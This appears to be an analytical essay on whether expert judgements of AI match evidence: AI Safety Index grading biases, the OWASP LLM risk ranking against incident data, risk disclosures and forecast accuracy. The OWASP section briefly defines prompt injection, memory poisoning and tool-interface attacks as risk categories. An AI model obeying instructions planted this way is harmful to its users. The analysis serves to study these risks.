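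Inside Higher Ed quotes Morse, the magazine's representative, as saying that its reputation scores are stable because colleges change slowly, and that the colleges with the best reputations also have the best graduation and admissions figures. Bastedo countered that reputation mainly measures past rankings.

Both could be right. A high rank attracts well-prepared students, who are more likely to graduate, so a reputation that began as an accident can become accurate. Something similar could happen in AI if researchers who care about safety prefer to join the company with the best reputation for it.

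In a review of international university rankings, the research organisation NORC (2025) warns that earlier subjective measures may largely or even entirely determine what respondents think of a university. Business researchers have had similar trouble with *Fortune* magazine's ratings of admired companies, and have tried to remove the influence of financial results. But if good management also makes companies profitable, removing everything that profits can predict also removes real differences in management.

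The AI Safety Index could suffer from anchoring as well. Only one of the seven reviewers for July 2026 was new to the panel, and the December 2025 grades were public. Across the eight companies in both editions, the earlier letter grades correlate at about 0.93 with the new overall scores. Morse's defence applies here too, since companies' safety practices may not change much in seven months. The reviewers also moved Meta up two places and xAI down three, so they weren't just repeating their earlier judgments.

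Errors from anchoring would last longer in this index than in a college ranking. Suppose reviewers carry 40% of any error in a published grade into the next edition. A company's grade that is one point too high would still be 0.4 points too high in the next edition and 0.16 points too high in the one after. In a ranking where reputation counts for a quarter of the score and hard data for the rest, the same error would shrink to 0.1 points and then 0.01.

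### What the AI companies' grades have in common

The July 2026 grades show a pattern that a halo could explain. Here are the grades for three of the six domains, converted to points on the Future of Life Institute's scale:

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
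| Meta | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| xAI | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

To calculate the correlation between two domains, we multiply each company's distance from the average in one domain by its distance from the average in the other, and add up the results. We then divide that total by the square root of the product of the two domains' sums of squared distances. The correlation is 8.16/√(9.25 × 8.10), or 0.94, for risk assessment and information sharing, and 4.95/√(9.25 × 7.36), or 0.60, for risk assessment and current harms.

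The other domains follow the same pattern. Correlations between domains range from 0.85 to 0.97 for every pair that doesn't include current harms. Current harms correlates with the other five at 0.60 to 0.79. It is also the domain that relies most on benchmarks, which make up four of its nine indicators.

A halo effect would produce this pattern if reviewers' general opinions of a company influenced most of their grades but had less influence where they had test scores to look at. One reviewer hinted at this by describing Alibaba Cloud as "stronger than expected in terms of benchmark performance". The reviewer had presumably expected less until they saw the scores, and in a domain without benchmarks they might have kept that lower expectation.

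Unbiased reviewers could have produced the same pattern, because most domains depend on what companies disclose. One risk assessment indicator is how openly a company describes its elicitation, its methods for getting a model to show everything it can do. Six questions in the institute's company survey were about external testing, which is also part of risk assessment, and answering the survey counts towards information sharing. A company that says nothing will therefore do badly in both domains, however careful it is. Benchmarks are less affected, since outsiders can test a model without the company's help.

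The companies may also really differ in this way. A company with a large safety team can run more tests and has more to publish. Its benchmark scores also depend on other things, such as how it trained the model to respond to harmful requests.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.60 comes mostly from Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both got an F for risk assessment and a C- for current harms. Without them, the two correlations are 0.95 and 0.88. All three explanations fit these two companies. Reviewers outside China may think less of them, they publish little about their testing, and they may well be better at preventing harmful chatbot behavior than at checking for dangerous capabilities.

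The high correlation of 0.94 also rests on less evidence than it seems to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have the same grade for risk assessment, so most of the correlation comes from the gap between these three companies and the other six. The standard 95% intervals run from 0.75 to 0.99 for the higher correlation and from −0.11 to 0.90 for the lower one. Even these intervals assume that the nine companies are a random sample, which they aren't.

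With several hundred companies, researchers could compare those that disclose similar amounts but have different reputations, or those that have similar reputations but disclose different amounts. There are hardly any such pairs among nine companies. The companies with the best reputations for safety are also large, well funded and relatively open, so any of these traits could explain their grades.

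### Grading without the name

An experiment could separate these explanations better than more correlations could. The institute's reviewers know which company they are grading. A test could give half of them the usual evidence and the other half the same evidence with company names removed. If the reviewers who saw Anthropic's name graded it higher, the difference would be the effect of the name.

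Seven reviewers are too few for this. If reviewers typically differ by about 0.7 grade points, each group would need about 31 of them for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a grade point on one company. The institute would have to recruit reviewers from outside the panel.

Experts may also recognise a company from its policies. Anyone who follows the field would know that the framework with a "Responsible Scaling Officer" is Anthropic's. The organisers could rewrite the evidence in neutral language and ask graders afterwards which company they thought it described. They could also invent a policy and randomly assign graders to be told that it came from Anthropic, that it came from Mistral, or nothing about its source. This would deceive some graders, but it guarantees that everyone sees the same policy.

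A difference between blind and named grades wouldn't always be bias. A reviewer who knows that Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement has good reason to doubt its whistleblowing policy, but couldn't use that knowledge if the company's name and record were hidden. Blind grading therefore works better for questions about documents, such as whether a policy is thorough, than for questions about whether a company will follow it.

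Giving each grader only one domain would be simpler. Someone who grades only risk assessment can't let their opinion of it affect a company's grade for information sharing. The institute already limits some reviewers to certain domains, but it chooses those domains based on the reviewers' expertise. Randomly assigning domains among people qualified to grade several would make the comparison fairer, though it still wouldn't remove the effect of a company's reputation if all the graders share the same impression.

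The easiest step would be to publish the individual grades. Researchers could then compare how strongly grades in two domains correlate when the same reviewer gave both and when different reviewers did. If the first correlation were 0.9 and the second 0.7, reviewers' personal impressions would probably explain much of the gap. A high correlation between different reviewers' grades could reflect shared reputation, shared evidence or real differences.

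Individual grades would also show how much of the variation comes from the companies rather than the reviewers. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites a study of job performance in which only 21–25% of the variation in ratings reflected the person being rated. If the figure for AI companies were 25%, averaging seven reviewers would raise it to 70%, but only if their errors were independent. The figure for a single reviewer is probably higher than 25%, because the companies in the index differ so much.

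The institute promised its reviewers confidentiality. Removing their names might not be enough to keep that promise, since an expert on governance could be easy to identify from the domains they graded. But the institute could calculate the two correlations itself and publish only those.

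## Do expert rankings of AI risks agree with the incident record?

If experts can share a mistaken impression of a company, they can also share one of a risk. One way to check is to compare how experts rank risks with how often each risk appears in incident records. A comparison from August 2026 found little agreement, but it's hard to say whether that is evidence against the rankings or the records.

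### Testing the OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes rankings of software security risks. One of its lists covers applications built on large language models, such as customer service chatbots, and companies use it to decide which defences to pay for. The ranking in the latest edition relies mostly on a survey in which about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance, although OWASP (2026) describes the edition as the work of hundreds of experts, based on thousands of real incidents.

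Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared that vote with public records. Wilson founded the list and Lambros helps lead it, so they were testing their own project, as they acknowledge.

Of the 6,639 records labelled in the study, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities and only 342 from AIAAIC, the repository of AI harms and controversies. About 95% of the "incidents" are therefore reports of software flaws. A flaw may have been fixed before any attacker used it, and so harmed nobody. The study mostly compares what practitioners worry about with the kinds of bugs people report.

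Three language models assigned each record to one of the 20 risks or marked it as outside the list. A person checked samples to estimate two error rates. Precision is the share of records filed under a risk that belong there, and recall is the share of records belonging there that the models found. The basic correction is

true number = number filed × precision / recall

If the models file 100 records under a risk with 80% precision and 50% recall, 80 of those records are correct and about 160 records in total should belong under that risk. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that some applications search for relevant text. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model to include the uncertainty in these rates in the final ranks.

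The correction is weakest for the 342 harm records. Nobody checked the models' precision on them, so Lambros and Wilson assumed an average of 50%. For 16 of the 20 risks, they also had no direct measure of recall and assumed about 1%. If applied directly, these assumptions would make one harm record count as about 50 incidents, so a few news stories could move a risk far up the ranking.

### How well did the two rankings agree?

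Lambros and Wilson measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse. They used a weighted version, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

*κ* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people each sort nine risks into a top, middle and bottom third, and every step between their placements of a risk counts as one point of disagreement. Random sorting would produce 8 points on average. If their total is 6, kappa is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25.

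The practitioners' ranking and the incident ranking had a kappa of 0.20, so they disagreed only a fifth less than chance would predict. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, which is compatible with no relationship at all or with moderate agreement. It is so wide partly because the comparison covers only 17 risks. Lambros and Wilson left out three whose records came almost entirely from one type of database. The incident ranks are also very uncertain, as the table of the five largest mismatches shows:

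| Risk | Practitioners' rank (90% interval) | Incident rank (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

### Explaining the mismatches

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model do something its developer didn't intend. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend against these attacks so actively that few succeed and become public. The published list, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, gives the same reason: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

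Lambros offered a different explanation later that month in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). Vulnerability databases record a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. A model that follows a malicious instruction is working as designed, but on text it shouldn't have trusted, so there may be no affected version to list or patch to release.

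If the defences work, the low count is roughly right, and prompt injection deserves first place only because of what would happen without them. If the databases can't record the attacks, many attacks may be succeeding without being counted. Researchers could learn more by sampling attacks known to have worked and checking how many have a database entry.

Misinformation has the opposite problem. In the OWASP list, misinformation means false or unsupported output that looks credible enough for someone to act on. But according to Lambros and Wilson, many of the records are about deepfakes and deliberate disinformation, which practitioners may not have had in mind when they voted. The list covers weaknesses in applications, not things people do with AI, such as making deepfakes. These records also come from AIAAIC, the part of the data with the weakest correction, so misinformation's second place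 may not mean much.

Persistent memory poisoning means planting false information in what an AI system remembers between sessions. MCP tool interface exploitation means attacking the standard connection between a model and outside tools. Lambros and Wilson say both threats are too new to have left many records. This is plausible, and it can be tested over the next few years, when records should start to accumulate. For now, the data place each threat anywhere from 6th to 20th, a range too wide to rank either with much precision.

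Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 records in "Weaponized LLM abuse" to a broad definition that includes AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes, but this can't fully explain the count. The dataset has only 342 harm records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from vulnerability databases, where there is little reason to list deepfakes. The language models may have misfiled hundreds of ordinary software flaws. If so, this mismatch has little to do with the practitioners' judgement.

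### Three parts vote, one part data

Lambros and Wilson then combined the two rankings. They converted the votes and the incident rates to a common scale, measured in standard deviations from the average, and gave the votes 75% of the weight:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

The choice of weights can change the ranking. Suppose one risk scores 1.5 in the vote and −0.2 in the incident data, while another scores −0.4 and 1.8. The first risk ranks higher with the 75/25 weights (1.08 to 0.15), but the second ranks higher with equal weights (0.70 to 0.65).

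Lambros and Wilson gave the vote more weight than the data because the list is meant to express practitioners' consensus and the data are noisy. They wanted the data to move a risk noticeably up or down the list without overturning that consensus. This is a reasonable way to edit a list, but the weights don't estimate which source is more accurate. The practitioners also judged importance, while the records measure frequency, so the average isn't a clear measure of either.

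Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure (leaks of private data) are together at the top of the blended ranking, and first and second in the published list. Misinformation came second in the incident data but rose only from ninth to seventh in the published list. Unbounded consumption, in which attackers run up huge computing bills or overload a service, rose from tenth to sixth. The incident data did not affect its place in the blend, because Lambros and Wilson ranked it and two other risks by votes alone.

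Lambros advises companies to spend money first on risks where the vote and the record agree, since two sources of evidence then support the same priority. The sources are only partly independent, because security practitioners presumably read vulnerability reports for work. It is also somewhat unclear where the two agree. In an OWASP press release (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the agreement is clearest for excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power to act than it needs. Lambros and Wilson instead give sensitive information disclosure as their example.

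### Is the expert ranking "robust"?

The practitioners voted without using a classifier (a system that assigns records to risks), so no classifier could have changed their ranking. Lambros and Wilson nevertheless conclude that this expert ranking is robust because "four frontier classifiers and a ground-truth check do not move it".

The checks tested the incident ranking. Lambros and Wilson had four language models relabel a test set and compared their accuracy with that of the existing classifier. On a measure that gives rare risks as much weight as common ones, the classifier scored 0.863 and the four language models scored between 0.691 and 0.744. The classifier's ranking of the risks had a correlation of 0.918 with a ranking based on human labels.

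This is some evidence that a different classifier would produce much the same incident ranking. If so, the practitioners' disagreement with that ranking is harder to attribute to labelling errors.

The checks have weaknesses even as a test of the incident ranking. Three of the four challengers were the models that had labelled the records. It is also unclear which classifier they were challenging. Lambros and Wilson say the classifier never marks a record as outside the list, but report that their three models did so for 2,394 records.

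One reviewer, the project's author, produced all the human labels, covering 1,200 records. The project used these labels both to calibrate the classifier and to evaluate it. The reviewer first labelled each record without seeing the models' answers, and disagreed with them 75% of the time. In the final labels, the reviewer overruled the models on 553 records (46%). If the 75% applies to all 1,200 records, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least 347 times after seeing it. The reviewer may have been correcting real mistakes, or may have anchored on the models' answers.

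Agreement was also low on 46 incidents involving AI agents that another OWASP group had collected. Only 26% of Lambros and Wilson's labels matched that group's. Lambros and Wilson call their whole analysis exploratory and say it still needs independent labels and an independent statistical review.

### What developers, researchers and incident reports emphasise

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) compared the risks that developers describe, the risks that researchers describe, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Comparing with recorded harms avoids the problem of counting bugs.

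For the developers' views, the team downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of these were still an unfilled template. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest. For the researchers' views, the team used MIT's AI Risk Repository, which at the time listed 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. It then compared all three sources using the same seven categories. In this table, the first row combines two categories, and the researchers' figure there is what remains after subtracting the others:

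| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence for developers is fairly strong on malicious use, which made up 22% of incidents but only 4% of developers' mentions. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Malicious use made up 17% of researchers' mentions, which isn't far from 22%, so "blind spot" seems too strong for them.

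In other categories, researchers mentioned a risk much more often than it appeared in the incident data. Rao and colleagues describe this attention as forward-looking, because social and economic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may be right, but if paying a risk less attention than its incidents suggest counts as a blind spot and paying it more counts as foresight, the comparison could never show that researchers worry too much about a risk.

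These percentages reflect how often sources list a risk, not how likely it is. A framework that divides inequality into four risks adds four to the researchers' total, even if its authors think all four are unlikely. Duplication is a bigger problem for the developers' figures. Of the model cards with risk sections, 96% had exact copies of other cards' text, and the team deliberately kept the duplicates in this comparison to capture how often each risk came up. If thousands of developers copy a warning about bias from one popular model, their cards show how widely the warning spread, but not that thousands of people independently thought about bias.

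### What companies tell their investors

Companies' warnings to investors are another kind of expert judgement. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and misleading warnings can have legal consequences. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether these warnings covered the AI incidents that later happened.

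The team collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models coded both the incidents and the filings using the 24 risk types that the Delphi panel had rated. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after:

| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents |
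| --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only afterwards | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only beforehand | 7 (0.4%) |
| Never | 950 (50.0%) |

In their filings, companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of "social system harms", which include damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed the first type of risk but not the second.

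Companies that disclose many risks could match many incidents by luck. To check this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. With random matching, companies would have warned in advance about the relevant type of risk for 29% of social system harms, but they actually did so for 1%. They seem to leave out harms for which nobody is likely to make them pay. This fits the legal purpose of the filings, which is to protect investors. A missing warning is therefore poor evidence that a company thinks a harm is unlikely.

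The 50% figure also doesn't measure how well companies judge risks. One general sentence about a type of risk counted as disclosure, and the study didn't penalise warnings about things that never happened, so a company that listed all 24 types would have got a perfect score. Companies listed more risks over time, and the share of incidents whose risk type they never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this could reflect more cautious lawyers as well as better foresight. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

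### The Delphi panel and 54,386 news incidents

The severity ratings from the Delphi panel run by Saeri and colleagues can also be compared with incident data. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, used software to find 264,776 news reports of specific AI incidents, mostly in Chinese and English, and grouped them into 54,386 incidents. They labelled these with a version of the same MIT taxonomy that the panel used. The names of RiskNet's most common categories match the names the panel saw, so the two top fives can go side by side:

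| | Most severe, according to the Delphi panel | Most frequent in RiskNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities | Lack of capability or robustness (19.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics | Weapons and cyberattacks (18.2%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Fraud and scams (11.8%) |
| 4 | Power centralization | False information (11.1%) |
| 5 | False information | AI security vulnerabilities (9.1%) |

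Two risks appear in both lists. Two lists of five picked at random from 24 risks would share at least two about 27% of the time, so this overlap is little evidence of agreement.

Even the categories that the surveys and the incident data share may cover different things in each. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes everything from simple malware to biological weapons. News reports probably contain many cases of malware, while an expert who gives the category a high chance of killing a million people is presumably thinking of biological weapons.

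RiskNet's labels are also unreliable. The model that assigned them scored 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It scored only 0.37 when every category counted equally, so it probably does much worse on rare categories. About two-thirds of the reports came from one commercial collection of Chinese news, while most of the panel came from Europe and North America. Zhang and colleagues warn that their counts reflect media coverage and don't fully measure AI harm.

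### Why rankings and records disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the most frequent harms are not always the most severe. Suppose AI scams hit 50,000 people a year and cost each of them $20,000, or $1 billion in total. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack on power grids that would cost $100 billion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. An expert who ranks the grid attack first is right, although the year's records will probably show 50,000 scams and no grid attacks. The OWASP practitioners voted on importance, so even perfect experts and a perfect database could have produced a kappa of 0.20. Researchers could reduce this problem if they weighted records by the damage done and asked experts about frequency and severity separately.

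Other risks don't produce discrete events to record. A race between companies may make many accidents more likely, but no news story will report the race as an incident. RiskNet's software found about 777,000 reports about AI risk and set aside roughly two-thirds of them, mostly because they discussed a risk without describing a specific enough event. Collecting more incidents won't help much in measuring such risks. Market shares might show whether power is becoming concentrated, and repeated surveys might show whether people still trust the same sources of facts. An expert who says a harm is too gradual to appear in incident data should be able to name other evidence that would show it, since otherwise nothing could count against the claim.

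Finally, one of the measures may be wrong. Experts can badly misjudge how common something is, as the fourfold overestimates of bribery in Africa showed. Lambros and Wilson list recent news and last year's ranking among the things that may have influenced their voters. The records can also be wrong, and they differ so much from one another that no expert ranking could match them all. Discrimination and toxic content made up 27% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues studied. In RiskNet, none of the three types of risk in that category reached the top six, so together they can account for at most about 18%. Security vulnerabilities and attacks made up only 1% of Rao and colleagues' incidents, while vulnerability databases supplied 95% of the records in the OWASP test.

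Razafindrakoto and Roubaud asked experts to guess a survey's results, and the same method could help to isolate experts' errors about AI risks. Researchers could ask experts what share of next year's entries in a named database will fall into each category, using the database's own definitions. Severity and unrecorded harms would not affect the comparison, because experts would be predicting only what the database will contain. No published study appears to have done this for AI risks. Accurate guesses would show only that experts know what gets recorded, but flaws in the database could not easily explain large errors.

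## How accurate have expert forecasts about AI been?

Most of the AI forecasts with known outcomes are about AI capabilities, which experts have usually underestimated. There is much less evidence on whether experts also misjudge harm.

### How to score a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance will happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, because a single 10% event that happens could be the one in ten.

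It also isn't enough. Someone who lives where it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling the wet days from the dry ones. For one forecast it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

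Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that a new model will pass a test and a 30% chance that its release will be late. The model passes and is released on time, so she scores 0.04 and 0.09, an average of 0.065. Ben gives 99% and 60% for the same events. He scores better than Ana on the first forecast (0.0001) but worse on the second (0.36), so his average is worse, at 0.18.

Exaggerating makes your score worse on average. If you believe the probability is *q* but say *p*, your expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*.

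A forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be checked against the outcome in time to be useful. A forecaster's credentials, reasoning and agreement with colleagues are indirect evidence of accuracy. The only direct test is to score the same people on questions that have already been settled, which in AI are mostly questions that looked only a few years ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest such test comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe were much lower than the Delphi panel's. The tournament put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions with known outcomes.

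Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
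| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the specialists 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. The specialists did better, but both scores are very poor. The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected in 2022, and anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to get all four wrong.

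Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that specialists did worse on some climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

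The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their knowledge may partly explain their better results on AI, but general optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple predictions that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

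### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, so they might have learned from their mistakes since. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which began in June 2025 and had 339 experts by that November, provides some early evidence. On three questions, AI has already reached or come close to what the median expert expected much later:

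| Question | Median expert | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
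| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The apparent five-year error is based on a test set of only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment. The best models had solved one each when the panel made its forecasts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%. The test's problems also change over time, so later scores could be lower, although the best recorded score can't fall below 33%.

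The second result is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such tasks took 1.5 hours. The experts expected that length to double by the end of the year, but an Anthropic model doubled it before the survey closed.

These examples probably make the panel look less accurate than it is, because the institute chose them as highlights and forecasts that turn out about right are less newsworthy. A fair assessment would score every settled question, but most of the panel's questions won't be settled for years. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers life expectancy.

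Some questions cannot independently test experts' accuracy because the answers will be decided by expert opinion. A panel that consistently misjudges AI could still predict its own votes very well. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute will ask the panel, or a similar one, whether AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. It will treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists, which the median expert expects in 2050 if it happens this century. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

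### Does the Riemann proof count?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave this at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved when the experts answered in August and September 2025.

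On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code, and that two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

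Under the panel's rules, the forecast comes true only if there is a credible report from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans who testify to substantial AI help have found one. If humans found it, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the Clay Institute called the proof historic but said it won't pay until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The panel's question doesn't require a prize, so this statement may well be enough. Alpöge has said that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The five mathematicians would still have to judge whether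 he could have managed without it, but it's hard to imagine anyone writing the proof's 17 million lines by hand.

There was an earlier candidate than the Riemann proof. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American wrote that this solved the Clay problem "as written". Since OpenAI credits the proof to its model, the vote on AI assistance might not be needed.

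The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have ruled yet. If it accepts either proof, the median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.81. For 2040, an expert who said 81% will score 0.04 and one who said 30% will score 0.49. If it waits for the Clay Institute's full acceptance, and that comes after 2027, the 10% forecast will score an excellent 0.01, even though AI did the mathematics in time.

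Some experts gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible. They may have misread the question, but they weren't necessarily pessimistic about AI. Others argued that current AI systems couldn't produce the deep new ideas such problems need, and that argument now looks wrong whatever the institute decides.

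The optimists had better grounds than it might have seemed. Many cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. A different company solved that problem, Navier–Stokes, about 20 months later.

Wording matters as much in other forecasts. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof wouldn't qualify, because Alpöge guided the search.

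### Dates that keep moving closer

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is harder to score because nobody was appointed to decide when a milestone had been reached. The researchers thought AI had at least a 50% chance of reaching each of two milestones by 2028, building a payment-processing website from scratch and downloading and fine-tuning a language model, both without human help. Current coding agents can very probably do both, so these milestones seem to have arrived a year or two early. It's too soon to judge the forecasts for larger milestones, such as machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047.

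Sarma and colleagues note that this date was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before, and the date for the full automation of labour had moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier.

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, but if they can predict that next year's evidence will make them expect faster progress, they should expect it now. Repeated revisions in the same direction are therefore a sign that forecasters have been reacting too slowly, though a run of surprises would produce the same pattern.

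The panel's forecasts are still changing. In 2025 and 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### From capabilities to risk

People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. The panel's answers allow a rough check on how much the panel could have underestimated the dangers.

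In 2025 the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, 49% for moderate and 28% for slow. In 2026 the median expert put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. If the figure for moderate progress lies somewhere between, the overall chance is

0.23 × 1% + 0.49 × (0.08% to 1%) + 0.28 × 0.08% = 0.29% to 0.74%

Someone who became certain of rapid progress would raise this risk estimate to 1%, which is 1.3 to 3.4 times as high. The calculation is approximate because it mixes averages and medians from different surveys. Underestimating the speed of progress could therefore make the experts' risk estimate too low by a factor of about three, but not by a factor of 100.

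A larger error would have to come from misjudging how dangerous each scenario is, and the settled questions provide no evidence of that. The error could go in either direction, because more capable systems can do more damage but can also be safer in ordinary use. The crash rate of driverless cars seems to have fallen by over 40% between 2024 and 2025, and someone who underestimated the technology could easily have overestimated how often the cars would crash.

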